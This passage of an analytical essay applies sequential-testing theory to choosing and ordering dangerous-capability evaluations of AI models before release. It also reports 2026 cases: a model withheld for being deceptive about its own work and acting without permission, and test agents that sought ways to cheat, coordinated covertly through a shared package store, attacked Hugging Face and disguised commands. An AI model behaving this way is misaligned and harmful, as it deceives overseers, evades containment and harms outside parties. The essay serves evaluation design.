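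Even a developer that knows a model's score exactly may remain unsure whether the model is dangerous. In the earlier example of a screening test, a score above the line raises the developer's belief that the model is dangerous to only 51%. Multiplying likelihood ratios over hundreds of questions would suggest much greater confidence, but only by treating every answer as new evidence about danger. Once the developer knows whether the score is above the line, more questions of the same kind will not change its belief, and it has to run a different evaluation to learn more.

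## What changes when a single result can nearly settle the matter?

The answer to one short question moves the belief by a few percentage points, but seeing a model carry out a dangerous task from start to finish can move it from 50% to nearly 100%. The maximum-volatility rule ranks tests only by how widely they spread the belief, which is enough when every result changes the belief very little. When a result can change it a lot, two tests can spread the belief equally and still differ in value, and which one is better can depend on how long testing will last.

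### Two tests with the same variance

Suppose a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and the developer must decide which it is. Either kind of mistake carries a loss of 1. The developer can run at most two tests, each of which adds a loss of c, and the results are independent given whether the model is dangerous.

There are two kinds of test to choose from. In a proof test, a success shows that the model is dangerous, but a failure is only weak evidence of safety. In this example, a dangerous model succeeds 40% of the time and a safe one never does. The other, the symmetric test from the earlier example, is right 75% of the time.

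The proof test succeeds with probability 0.2 overall and raises the belief to 100%. A failure lowers it to 37.5%. The symmetric test moves the belief to 75% or 25%, with equal probability. The variances are

proof test: 0.2 × 0.5² + 0.8 × 0.125² = 0.0625

symmetric test: 0.25² = 0.0625

The maximum-volatility rule therefore can't rank these tests. This matters here, though it wouldn't in the diffusion limit, where tests with equal volatility are interchangeable under every stopping rule.

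If the developer can run only one test, the symmetric test gives the wrong verdict 25% of the time. With the proof test, the developer calls the model safe whenever the test finds no proof of danger. This misses 60% of dangerous models, so the verdict is wrong 30% of the time. The error rate after one test is 0.5 minus the average distance that the belief moves. The symmetric test always moves it by 0.25. The proof test moves it by 0.5 a fifth of the time and by 0.125 otherwise, an average of only 0.2. Variance gives extra weight to the rare large move, but a developer about to decide benefits only in proportion to the move's size.

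With two tests, the developer can repeat the proof test after a failure. The developer then misses a dangerous model only if both attempts fail, which happens 36% of the time, so the overall error rate is 0.18.

Starting with the symmetric test is now worse. If the result points to danger, the belief in danger rises to 75% and the error rate stays at 25% whichever test comes second, because a contradictory symmetric result would only bring the belief back to 50%, and a proof test that finds nothing would leave it at 64%. If the first result points to safety, the belief falls to 25%, and a proof test lowers the error rate from 25% to 15%. The average error rate over the two cases is 20%.

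| Tests allowed | Error rate if the symmetric test comes first | Error rate if the proof test comes first |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Two | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Counting each test as a loss of c has the same effect as limiting the number of tests. Repeating the proof test after a failure takes 1.8 tests on average, because the first attempt succeeds 20% of the time. Starting with the symmetric test and following a safe result with a proof test takes 1.5. The first plan is better when 0.18 + 1.8c is less than 0.20 + 1.5c, that is, when c is below 1/15, or about 0.067.

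| Cost of each test | Best plan | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/15 | Proof test, repeated after a failure | 0.18 + 1.8c |
| 1/15 to 0.10 | Symmetric test, then a proof test if the result points to safety | 0.20 + 1.5c |
| 0.10 to 0.25 | One symmetric test | 0.25 + c |
| Above 0.25 | Decide at once | 0.50 |

Separation holds only if the same test is best under every stopping rule, so two rules that favor different tests are enough to refute it. Let c be 0.05. If the developer tests only while its belief is between 40% and 60%, either test ends the campaign after one result, and the symmetric test is better, with an expected loss of 0.30 against 0.35 for the proof test. If the developer tests while its belief is between 30% and 70%, the symmetric test still ends the campaign after one result, with an expected loss of 0.30. But a failed proof test leaves the belief inside that range,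 so the developer runs the proof test again. This lowers the proof test's expected loss to 0.27, which makes it the better test.

Both tests require the same resources, there are only two hypotheses, and the results are independent. So large shifts in the evidence from single results are enough alone to prevent choosing the next test separately from deciding when to stop.

### How much the volatility rule loses outside the limit

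In Araman and Caldentey's four-action example, the best experiment changes with the belief when the experiments are informative. They tested two versions of their rule outside the limit. The fixed-test policy always runs the one experiment that the rule selects in the limit. The belief-dependent policy uses the exact probabilities to recalculate each experiment's variance after every result, then runs the one with the highest variance at the current belief. In the example, the belief-dependent policy selects experiment 4 for all beliefs from 0.45 to 0.61, although experiment 3 is best below 0.51.

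Araman and Caldentey compared both policies with the best possible one on 500 random versions of their online vote, each with five products. For each version, they recorded the largest share of the best achievable payoff that each policy lost at any starting belief. A higher k means more frequent and less informative votes.

| k | Fixed test: average loss | Fixed test: largest loss | Belief-dependent: average loss | Belief-dependent: largest loss |
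|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.39% | 26.19% | 0.56% | 4.09% |
| 10 | 1.77% | 22.95% | 0.12% | 1.47% |
| 100 | 0.87% | 13.67% | 0.26% | 3.56% |
| 1,000 | 0.27% | 1.99% | 0.15% | 1.87% |
| 10,000 | 0.13% | 0.87% | 0.09% | 0.43% |

Both policies take their stopping thresholds from the diffusion limit, so these losses include mistakes in stopping as well as in choosing tests. The fixed test does well on average but can lose a quarter of the payoff in a bad case. Choosing the test based on the current belief removes most of that risk. With 15 products, computing this policy took about a second, compared with nearly seven hours for the best policy.

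One-step lookahead, a more obvious shortcut, did much worse. It picks each test as if the decision had to follow immediately after the result. Over 1,000 random problems with ten products, its payoff was on average 10.34% lower than the belief-dependent policy's. A developer makes the same mistake by running the strict audit first because it is the better choice when only one test is left.

Poor stopping decisions also led to losses. In another 100 problems, the seller used the belief-dependent rule but had to collect a fixed number of votes. Even with the best fixed number, around 40, it lost about 15% compared with a seller free to stop at any time. With far too few or far too many votes, it lost 20% or more.

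These simulations leave out tests where a single result can nearly settle the matter. Araman and Caldentey drew each product's appeal to voters at random from 0 to 1. With five products and k = 1, no vote can have a likelihood ratio above about 4.5 or below 0.22. A success on the near-proof test described earlier had a ratio of 40, and a success on a true proof test has an infinite one. The simulations also use a single payoff function and a single model of voting, with two hypotheses and free tests. The average loss of 0.56% is good evidence that the belief-dependent rule copes with moderately informative tests, but it isn't evidence about a menu that includes proof tests, where the rule may have no preference between two tests and the wrong choice can raise the error rate from 25% to 30%.

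### Looking for evidence for or against the current belief

Running proof tests more often doesn't necessarily bring back the diffusion limit. Suppose a developer splits a day-long search for a dangerous ability into a hundred short attempts, each with a much smaller chance of success. Each failure is weak evidence, but a success still settles the matter. As the attempts become shorter and more frequent, successes approach a Poisson process, arriving at random moments with a constant average rate. The developer's belief that the model has the ability falls slowly as attempts fail and jumps to 100% when one succeeds.

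Che and Mierendorff (2018), in *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention*, study a decision maker who chooses how to divide her attention between two sources of evidence and when to stop. Each source can produce proof of a different one of two hypotheses, and neither ever produces false proof.

In the first version of the problem, a decision-maker searches for proof in separate periods. A right decision is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −1, and each period of searching subtracts 0.125 from the payoff. If the proof she is looking for exists, she finds it in a given period with probability 0.85. Suppose she is deciding whether a model is dangerous or safe, and is 70% sure that it is dangerous.

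With one period, she should look for proof of safety, which is evidence against what she believes. If she finds none, she calls the model dangerous. This approach gives her an overall error rate of 4.5%. If she instead looked for proof of danger and found none, her belief that the model is dangerous would fall to 26%, and she would have to call it safe. Her overall error rate with that approach would be 10.5%.

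With two periods, she should look for proof of danger first. She finds it 59.5% of the time and stops. Otherwise she looks for it again, and the overall error rate falls to about 1.6%. After costs, this plan is worth 0.793, compared with 0.785 for a single search for proof of safety. Che and Mierendorff find that looking first for proof of the more likely hypothesis is best when the belief is between 27% and 73%. When the belief is more extreme but searching is still worthwhile, she should look for proof against the more likely hypothesis.

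In the continuous version, the best policy depends on the cost of delay:

- If delay is very expensive, she decides at once.
- At a moderate cost, she looks for proof against the likelier hypothesis. While she finds none she grows more confident, and eventually she decides without proof. This is fast, but she is sometimes wrong.
- At a low cost, she does the same when she is already fairly sure. When she is very unsure, she looks for proof of the likelier hypothesis instead. If none appears, she becomes less sure, until she divides her attention equally between the sources and waits for proof of one hypothesis or the other. This can take a long time, but she is never wrong.

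A change in the penalty for delay can therefore change which source she should use, even if her belief stays the same. Separation fails here, although testing is continuous and nearly every moment of it provides only weak evidence, because separation requires even the rare results to be weak.

Safety testing usually lacks one of the two sources. A working attack proves that a model has an ability, but it is hard to think of a result that only a model without the ability could produce. A developer that thinks its model is safe can still follow the moderate-cost policy by looking for proof of danger and stopping after enough failed attempts. If it thinks the model is dangerous, it can't look for proof of safety in the same way and has to rely on noisier tests.

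### When a rare decisive result is worth the wait

Che and Mierendorff fix the two sources in advance. In Zhong's *Optimal Dynamic Information Acquisition* (2019), the decision maker can design any stream of evidence, at a cost that depends on how fast it reduces her uncertainty. She can choose frequent weak results, rare strong ones or a mixture. She also discounts later payoffs.

Zhong proves that a decision maker should wait for rare, strong results. The best signal supports the hypothesis she already thinks likelier and is precise enough for her to act on immediately. If it doesn't arrive, she becomes less sure and then looks for a signal that is more precise but even rarer. Gradual learning, as in a diffusion, is worse at almost every belief.

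An example in Zhong (2017), *Time preference and information acquisition*, shows why. The decision maker starts with a belief of 50%, wants to know the truth for certain, and receives a payoff of e^(−t) if she decides at time t. She can learn in three ways, each taking one unit of time on average.

| Way of learning | Time of the decision | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rare decisive results | Highly variable | 0.500 |
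| A continuous noisy signal | Less variable | 0.459 |
| Building up evidence to a fixed finishing time | Always 1 | 0.368 |

With discounting, a more variable finishing time has a higher expected value for the same average. An even chance of finishing at time 0 or time 2 is worth (1 + 0.135)/2, or about 0.57, while finishing at time 1 for certain is worth 0.37. Rare decisive results give the best chance of finishing very early. They also bring the risk of a long wait, but this does less harm because discounting has already reduced the value of finishing late.

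If the loss from delay grows at a constant rate, the three methods are equally good. If a developer would lose a lot by missing a launch date and little by finishing just before it, the predictable method may well be best. The value of a proof test therefore depends partly on how the loss from delay grows over time. In the diffusion limit, the way this loss grows has much less effect on the choice of test, because the test with the highest volatility finishes sooner on every path.

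Araman and Caldentey also discount later payoffs, but their result doesn't contradict Zhong's, because no decisive tests are available in the limit they study. Zhong's result is restricted too, because the cost of evidence in his model makes rare and gradual learning equally fast on average, whereas a real proof test might be much slower or faster than the alternatives.

*When and what to learn in a changing world* (2025) studies a setting where the truth can change, and the best evidence in the limit again comes as rare, decisive breakthroughs. In some cases, the decision maker stops gathering evidence after a breakthrough and starts again once her belief has drifted far enough. A developer could do something similar after release, when new tools or further training may change what an AI model can do.

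### Why a success is worth more than a failure

A model is unlikely to complete a difficult dangerous task by luck, but it can fail one for many reasons besides a lack of ability. In the two-test example, a failed proof test has a likelihood ratio of only 0.6, because 60% of dangerous models fail it too.

The table shows how many failures it takes to lower a belief from 25% to below 10%, the release threshold used earlier, if a safe model never succeeds.

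| Chance that a dangerous model succeeds on one attempt | Likelihood ratio of a failure | Failures needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.60 | 3 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 11 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 110 |

One success outweighs any number of failures in this calculation. If the same problem makes several attempts fail, the failures are not independent, and the numbers in the last column are too low.

A success can also mislead, because the model may have seen the answer in training or a faulty grader may have accepted a failed attempt. If 1% of safe models appear to succeed, a success on the 40% test raises the belief from 25% to 93%. If 5% do, the belief rises only to 73%. A developer can check a success by reading the record of what the model did and running the task again with new material, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's browser test.

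This asymmetry is weaker for tendencies than for abilities. One working attack proves that a model can carry out the attack, but one dishonest answer doesn't prove that a model is too dishonest to release if its predecessor also gave some. The developer has to estimate how often the model answers dishonestly, which takes many results and comes closer to the conditions of the diffusion limit.

### Test results and release decisions in 2026

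The expert-led attacks that contributed to Astra's Critical rating are the clearest recent case of evidence close to proof, because a model without strong hacking abilities could hardly have carried them out. But OpenAI based its rating on the combined evidence, so we can't tell whether one of these results would have been enough on its own.

The case of Claude Mythos Preview is less clear. In the model's April 2026 system card, Anthropic wrote that a "large increase in capabilities" had led it to decide against general release. It instead gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. But Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available. The tests may therefore have settled the question without reversing a plan to release the model.

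In September, OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned October debut, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report by Zeff (2026). The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. In internal tests, however, it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model wasn't reliable enough to release safely.

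Of the three cases, this one gives the strongest evidence that testing can change a release decision. The evidence came from comparing the model's tendencies with those of an earlier model, not from a proof test. OpenAI cancelled the release because of a pattern of behaviour, which one or two more well-behaved answers would have done little to change.

Developers can also postpone a release to work on safeguards. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic was using the six weeks to develop protections against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Here again, one result can be decisive in only one direction, because a single successful attack shows that a safeguard can fail, while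 a failed attack leaves open whether the next one will succeed.

None of these developers has publicly attributed its decision to a single result. Proof tests still matter when choosing what to run next, because a success can settle whether a model has an ability and leave only the question of safeguards. A developer that ranks its evaluations by variance alone would treat the chance of such a success the same as a steady gain from a noisier test, although the two can call for different plans.

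## What changes when tests differ in cost and duration?

Araman and Caldentey assume that tests are free, but say in their conclusion that adding a cost, as clinical trials would require, would change the rule for choosing experiments and lead to earlier stopping. They don't derive the new rule, but it follows in a few lines from the diffusion equation. Choosing tests and deciding when to stop are still separate problems if the developer faces only discounting or only running costs, but usually not if it faces both.

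### Running costs and discounting

Suppose that each test has its own squared volatility σ² and costs c per unit of time while it runs. Where testing is worthwhile, the value function satisfies

r V = max over tests of [ σ² m − c ], with m = ½ p²(1 − p)² V″(p)

Here m is the gain from learning per unit of squared volatility, which is the same for every test. For the best test, rV equals σ²m − c, so m = (c + rV)/σ². For any other test, rV is at least σ²m − c, so (c + rV)/σ² is at least m. The developer should therefore run the test with the lowest

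(c + rV)/σ²

The numerator of this fraction is the money spent on testing per unit of time, plus the loss from postponing a payoff worth V by that long. The denominator is the speed of learning.

If tests are free, the numerator is just rV, which is the same for every test, so the developer picks the test with the highest σ², as before. If there is no discounting, the developer picks the test with the highest σ²/c. Neither rule depends on V, so the developer can apply either without knowing when it will stop testing.

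The change-of-clock argument also covers the case without discounting. The total cost is the sum of c/σ² along the path on the reference clock, so choosing the lowest c/σ² at every moment minimizes it for any stopping rule. *Investment Timing with Incomplete Information and Multiple Means of Learning* (Harrison and Sunar, 2015) reaches the same rule for a firm that studies a project before investing in it or abandoning it. Without discounting, the firm uses the way of learning with the lowest cost per unit of signal quality.

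With both discounting and running costs, the formula still includes V. The table compares a weak, cheap test with a strong, expensive one at a discount rate of 0.1. The last three columns give (c + rV)/σ², and lower values are better.

| Test | σ² | c | V = 1 | V = 3.5 | V = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Strong | 3 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The strong test is the better choice whenever V is above 3.5, even though it costs ten times as much and yields information only three times as fast. A day of delay does the same damage whichever test is running, and the strong test needs only a third as many days. Avoiding two-thirds of the delay is worth the much higher cost when a lot is at stake, but when little is at stake, the delay hardly matters and the developer does better to save money.

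V depends on when testing will stop, so the developer again has to decide which test to run and when to stop together. Suppose a right verdict is worth 5 and a wrong one 0. Solving the equation with both tests available shows that the developer should run the weak test while its belief is between about 0.33 and 0.67, switch to the strong test outside that range, and stop when the belief reaches about 0.23 or 0.77. At a belief of 0.7, V is about 3.6, so the strong test is better. If company policy instead requires testing to continue until the belief reaches 0.01 or 0.99, V at 0.7 is only about 2, because so much testing remains, and the weak test is better.

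The developer doesn't need this calculation if the stakes are very low or very high. With optimal stopping, V is at most the value of a right verdict and at least half of it, since a guess at even odds is right half the time. The weak test is therefore always best if a right verdict is worth less than 3.5, and the strong test if it is worth more than 7.

Moscarini and Smith (2001), in *The Optimal Level of Experimentation*, study an experimenter who can test at any intensity, with costs that rise faster than the intensity does. They prove that the best intensity rises with V. Since V is highest near the extreme beliefs at which she stops, she tests most heavily there rather than when she is most unsure. She is impatient, so she prefers to delay large costs until she is close to stopping. Moscarini and Smith find a similar pattern in drug development, where the required trials come in three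 phases of growing size.

For a developer that gains nothing by withholding a model, V is highest when the model looks safe, so the expensive test is most worthwhile then. OpenAI does nearly the opposite, using expensive tests when cheap ones can't rule out a danger. This can still make sense because one low score on a good screening test can end testing, which can't happen in the diffusion limit.

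Some tests are not worth running at any V. Harrison and Sunar show that, with discounting, the firm uses only methods on the convex envelope of cost plotted against signal quality. For example, a test with a squared volatility of 2 is halfway between the weak and strong tests. If it costs more than 0.55, the average of their costs, one of the other two is always better.

### Duration

Tests that take different amounts of time need only a small change to the formula. If a test takes d days on average and each run has an information score of S, its squared volatility per day is S/d. Suppose each run costs k and each day of testing costs w, for staff time or a postponed launch. The running cost is then w + k/d per day, and without discounting the developer should pick the test with the highest

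S/(k + wd)

For example, suppose a short test has a score of 0.02, costs $1,000 and takes a day, while a long one has a score of 0.2, costs $15,000 and takes five days. If time is free, the short test gives more information per dollar. If each day of delay costs more than $1,000, the long test does. So a developer has to estimate the cost of a day's delay before it can rank its evaluations.

### Choosing how hard to test

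In *A Sequential Testing Problem with Signal Control* (Campbell, Gaitsgori and Groenewald, 2025), the tester adjusts the strength of a continuous signal instead of choosing from a fixed set of tests. A signal of strength u has a squared volatility of u² and costs φ(u) per unit of time, on top of a fixed operating cost c. There are two hypotheses and no discounting.

They prove that if some strength minimises

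(φ(u) + c)/u²

then the tester should use that strength from start to finish and stop when the belief reaches one of two thresholds. This holds for practically any cost function φ, even one that jumps. The loss from a wrong verdict affects the thresholds but not the best strength. Campbell and colleagues assume that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, but say that unequal losses, which a safety developer would need, require only minor changes to the argument.

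Suppose φ(u) = u⁴, so that learning twice as fast costs four times as much. The best squared volatility then rises from 1 to 2 when the operating cost rises from 1 to 4, so a developer with an expensive team on standby should test more intensively.

Sometimes there is no best signal strength. If φ(u) = u², learning twice as fast costs only twice as much, and the formula becomes 1 + c/u². This keeps falling as u rises, so the tester can always do slightly better with a stronger signal and a shorter test. Campbell and colleagues can still calculate the lower limit that the cost approaches.

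### Several dangers with one decisive test each

So far, every test has provided a little evidence about the same question. At the opposite extreme, a developer might have several unrelated dangers to check, each with a single test that settles it. The developer releases the model only if it passes every test, and stops testing at the first failure.

The classical rule is to run the tests in order of cost divided by probability of failing, lowest first. Suppose two neighbouring tests have costs c₁ and c₂ and failure probabilities f₁ and f₂. Running test 1 first costs c₁ + (1 − f₁)c₂ on average, because the developer pays for test 2 only if the model passes test 1. Running test 2 first costs c₂ + (1 − f₂)c₁. Test 1 first is cheaper exactly when c₁/f₁ is less than c₂/f₂. Swapping neighbours doesn't change the expected cost of any other test, so the developer can keep lowering the total by swapping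 until the whole list is in order.

Suppose test A costs 1 and fails 10% of models, test B costs 10 and fails 50%, and test C costs 3 and fails 5%. The ratios of cost to failure rate are 10, 20 and 60.

| Order | Rule | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Lowest ratio first | 11.35 |
| B, A, C | Likeliest failure first | 11.85 |
| A, C, B | Cheapest first | 12.25 |
| C, B, A | Highest ratio first | 12.98 |

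Running the cheapest test first, as developers tend to do, is better than the worst order but misses the value of running B early. Half of all models fail B, and the developer doesn't have to pay to run C on those models.

The best order for the tests does not depend on the value of releasing the model, because about 43% of models pass all three tests in any order, and the order changes only the cost of testing. The value of release does determine whether to test at all. Testing is worthwhile only if release is worth more than about 26.5 with the best order, or about 30.4 with the worst.

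The developer has to finish every test before release, so the launch date is the same whatever order the tests run in. Discounting therefore doesn't make the decisions depend on each other here, although it did in the diffusion limit when tests also had running costs.

The rule applies only if a failure ends testing. If the developer responds to a failure by adding safeguards and continuing to test, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, it may end up running every test anyway. It then makes more sense to test first for the danger that would take longest to fix.

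### Deadlines

In the diffusion limit, a fixed deadline makes the remaining time valuable. Let ω be the value the developer loses for each unit of time that passes. The best test is then the one with the lowest

(c + rV + ω)/σ²

If tests are free, the one with the highest σ² is still best, so a developer can choose the test separately from deciding when to stop, whatever the deadline. If tests have running costs, a deadline makes the two decisions depend on each other, even without discounting. In the earlier example with no discounting, the weak test is better while ω is below 0.35 and the strong one is better above that. A developer that is still undecided shortly before a launch should therefore switch to the faster test, even if it is worse value for money.

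A deadline does less harm if the developer may stop early. Araman and Caldentey's simulated seller lost much less when it could stop collecting votes at any point up to a maximum than when it had to collect a fixed number, and the loss kept shrinking as the maximum rose. By the same reasoning, a minimum testing period could waste time on models whose results are already clear, though it might also protect against a developer that stops too soon.

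Deadlines also make rare decisive results less attractive, because the chance of finishing very early is no advantage when the verdict is due on a fixed date. In Zhong's example, where every way of learning takes one unit of time on average, suppose the developer has to give a verdict after half a unit. If it waits for a decisive result, it has a 39% chance of getting one by then and otherwise has to guess, so its verdict is right about 70% of the time. With steadily accumulated evidence, its verdict is right about 85% of the time.

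When tests check for separate dangers, a deadline may leave no time for some of them. If the developer would release the model anyway, the ratio rule is no longer enough, because it doesn't account for how harmful each danger is. In the example, the rule puts C last, so a short schedule would cut C. C detects a danger that 5% of models have, while B detects one that 50% have, so omitting C is the worse mistake if the danger it detects is more than ten times as harmful as the one B detects.

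### Parallel runs

If two tests give independent evidence, running them together adds their squared volatilities and their costs. Without discounting or a daily charge for time, this is never better than running only the test with the higher σ²/c. The weak and strong tests together have a σ²/c of 4/1.1, or about 3.6, compared with 10 for the weak test alone.

With discounting, the developer should add a test whenever its c/σ² is lower than the current value of (c + rV)/σ². In the example, it should add the strong test to the weak one once V exceeds about 2.3. It should never run the strong test alone, because the weak one adds information at such a low cost.

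If the developer can run unlimited copies of the same test at the same price, this reasoning leads to the extreme conclusion that it should buy all its tests at once, because each extra copy shortens the delay without raising the cost of the information. Moscarini and Smith note that this follows when costs rise in proportion to the number of tests run at once, but argue that real costs rise faster because parallel research tends to duplicate results. They also cite a proof by Cressie and Morgan that, if future payoffs are not discounted, testing one at a time is best when a batch costs at least as much as the same tests run separately.

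If the developer runs the tests in parallel, the ratio rule no longer matters, because the developer pays for all of them at the start. In the example, this raises the cost from an average of 11.35 to 14. If the tests take 1, 10 and 3 days, a model that passes them all is ready in 10 days instead of 14. The extra 2.65 is worth paying if releasing such a model a day earlier is worth more than about 1.55.

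### What evaluations cost and the harm they can do

Few figures for these formulas are public, apart from the token costs of some agentic tasks and the hours that experts spent on Anthropic's trial. Interpreting the results can also be expensive. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the API credits used to analyse what happened in an evaluation at roughly $400,000, which does not include the cost of running the evaluation. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so many long transcripts that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

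The investigators were studying the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which a test itself did harm. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began experiments with ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. While looking for ways to cheat, these agents found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents joined in, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. According to METR, they seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the scoring worked.

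A hazard like this adds to a test's cost only if the model is dangerous. Moscarini and Smith leave out such costs because they assume that the cost of testing doesn't depend on the truth. Without discounting, the developer can include them by letting the cost c depend on p, its probability that the model is dangerous. Suppose a contained test has a squared volatility of 1 and costs 0.1 per unit of time. A test with access to real tools has a squared volatility of 3 and costs 0.2 per unit of time, plus an expected harm of 0.5 per unit of time if the model is dangerous. The second test's expected cost is then 0.2 + 0.5p, so it is better value only while p is below 20%.

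The best test now changes with the belief, but it still doesn't depend on when testing will stop, because the developer can minimise c/σ² separately at each belief. Separation therefore still holds under this kind of hazard, as long as the harm comes in small, frequent amounts. The diffusion limit describes a break-in poorly, because a break-in is a single large event that is also strong evidence about the model.

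The developer also has to count harm to others, such as Hugging Face, which had no part in deciding to run the evaluation. A developer that counted only its own losses would underestimate the losses from the test with real tools. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR's team evaluated, the agents also damaged the evidence by disguising some of the commands they ran, although only on a small scale.

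## Does the separation survive when tests measure related abilities?

An AI model that is good at finding software flaws is probably also good at working for hours without help, because both depend on its general ability. A developer that tests one therefore learns something about the other. Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis (2021), in *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information*, prove that the choice of test can still be made separately from the decision to stop. Their result applies only when the decision depends on a single weighted sum of the abilities, and only for some patterns of correlation between them. If several dangers each matter on their own, this separation generally fails.

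When two abilities are correlated, a test of one is evidence about both. But if the tests' errors are correlated, for instance because the same weak prompting lowers a model's scores on both, the second result partly repeats the first one's mistake. *Optimal and Myopic Information Acquisition* (Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis, 2018) allows sources to share a lasting bias by treating the bias as one more unknown quantity. This works only if the sources together can separate the bias from the quantity that matters, which they can't do if every test misses the same danger.

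### One decision about several abilities

In the 2021 model, the abilities are unknown numbers θ₁ to θ_K. The developer's belief about them is jointly normal with covariance matrix Σ. Its diagonal entries Σᵢᵢ are the variances, and the other entries Σᵢⱼ are the covariances. The payoff depends only on the sum

ω = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α_Kθ_K

where the weights α are known and positive. (If a weight is negative, the developer can reverse the sign of that ability, which also reverses its correlations with the others.) The developer has one unit of testing effort per unit of time and can divide it among the abilities. Spending t units on an ability gives a reading of it with a normal error of variance 1/t, independent of the other errors. For any given belief, deciding earlier must never be worse than deciding later.

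In this setting, the variance of ω depends on how the developer has divided its testing time, not on the test results. For each possible finishing time, one division of that time gives the lowest variance. Separation holds if the best amount of time for each ability never falls as total testing time grows, because a single plan can then be best for every finishing time. Liang and colleagues compare this to a shopper who never buys less of any good when their income rises.

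For example, suppose two abilities are independent, with variances of 4 and 1 and equal weights. The developer should start with the first ability, because it is more uncertain. Each unit of time spent testing an ability adds 1 to its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. After 0.75 units of time, the first ability's precision has risen from 0.25 to 1, and the two variances match. From then on, the developer should divide its time evenly between the two.

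| Time spent | Variance of ω under the best plan | Variance of ω with an even split throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| 2.75 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

The developer can write this schedule down before testing starts, because the time for switching tests, 0.75, doesn't depend on the results, the payoffs or the stopping rule.

As in the case of two hypotheses, the proof measures progress by how much variance the developer has removed rather than by elapsed time. Measured this way, the developer's estimate of ω follows the same kind of random path under every plan, but the best plan removes any given amount of variance at least as early as any other. For example, it reduces the variance to 2 by time 0.75, while an even split takes until time 1. The developer can therefore copy any stopping rule designed for another plan and decide with equally good information, no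 later than under that plan.

Correlation changes the schedule. Let covᵢ be the covariance of ability i with ω, and number the abilities so that cov₁ is at least as large as cov₂. The developer should study only the first ability until time

t* = (cov₁ − cov₂) / (α₂ det Σ), with det Σ = Σ₁₁Σ₂₂ − Σ₁₂²

and then divide its time in the ratio α₁ to α₂. (The theorem as printed has α₁ in the denominator, but the proof and a worked example use α₂.) If the two abilities in the example had a correlation of 0.5, the first stage would last 1 unit of time instead of 0.75, because results on the first ability would also reduce uncertainty about the second.

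### When correlation breaks the result

With two abilities, the theorem holds exactly when cov₁ + cov₂ is at least zero, or

α₁(Σ₁₁ + Σ₁₂) + α₂(Σ₂₂ + Σ₁₂) ≥ 0

This is always true if the weights are equal or the correlation isn't negative. With more than two abilities, any one of these conditions is enough:

- The partial correlation between any two abilities, which controls for all the others, is never negative. Equivalently, no off-diagonal entry of Σ⁻¹ is positive.
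- No two abilities are positively correlated, and none has a negative covariance with ω.
- In each row of Σ⁻¹, the diagonal entry is at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the others. This holds if no covariance is larger in size than either ability's variance divided by 2K − 3, so with three abilities of equal variance, correlations of up to one third are safe.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Ordinary correlations of zero or more are not enough. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, three abilities have variances of 19, 5 and 2 and weights of 1, 1 and 20. The second ability has a covariance of 3 with each of the others, which are uncorrelated with each other. The best division of 15 units of time gives the first ability 1 unit, but the best division of 35 units gives it none.

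A simpler example has two abilities with variances of 10 and 1 and a covariance of −3 (correlation about −0.95). The developer wants to know ω = θ₁ + 4θ₂. The abilities' covariances with ω are −2 and 1, so their sum is negative and the condition fails. The variance of ω is 2 at the start.

| Time of the decision | Variance if all time goes to the first ability | Variance if all time goes to the second |
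|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.71 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 1.64 | 1.50 |

Studying only the first ability is best for a decision at time 0.25, but studying only the second is best for a decision at time 1. A developer that starts with the first and switches to the second at 0.25 has a variance of 1.52 at time 1, only slightly worse than the 1.50 from studying the second throughout. Still, no plan is best for both times, so the developer needs to know when it is likely to stop.

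Testing the first ability helps only if testing will be short, because its value at the start is as evidence about the second. A high θ₁ makes a low θ₂ likely, and θ₂ counts four times as much toward ω, so ω is probably low. This inference weakens as the developer learns θ₂ directly, while θ₁ still adds to ω in its own right. After two units of time on the second ability, the two effects cancel out and a brief test of the first is worth nothing.

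### Several separate dangers

A release decision often involves more than two hypotheses. If a model may or may not be dangerous in biology, cybersecurity and autonomous action, there are eight. Araman and Caldentey prove their result for two hypotheses and leave the general case to future work. They expect a version of the maximum-volatility rule to hold there, with a new definition of volatility and a best test that changes with the belief. They also conjecture that the decision to stop would again be separate from the choice of test.

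The curvature argument suggests that this is too optimistic. With two hypotheses, the curvature of the value function is the same for every test and drops out of the comparison. With more hypotheses, different tests can move the belief in different directions. The expected gain from a test per unit of time is then

½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ

Here Vᵢⱼ is the curvature of the value function in the beliefs about dangers i and j, and Aᵢⱼ is the covariance of the changes the test produces in those two beliefs. Tests that move the beliefs in different directions put weight on different curvatures, which depend on the payoffs and the stopping rule.

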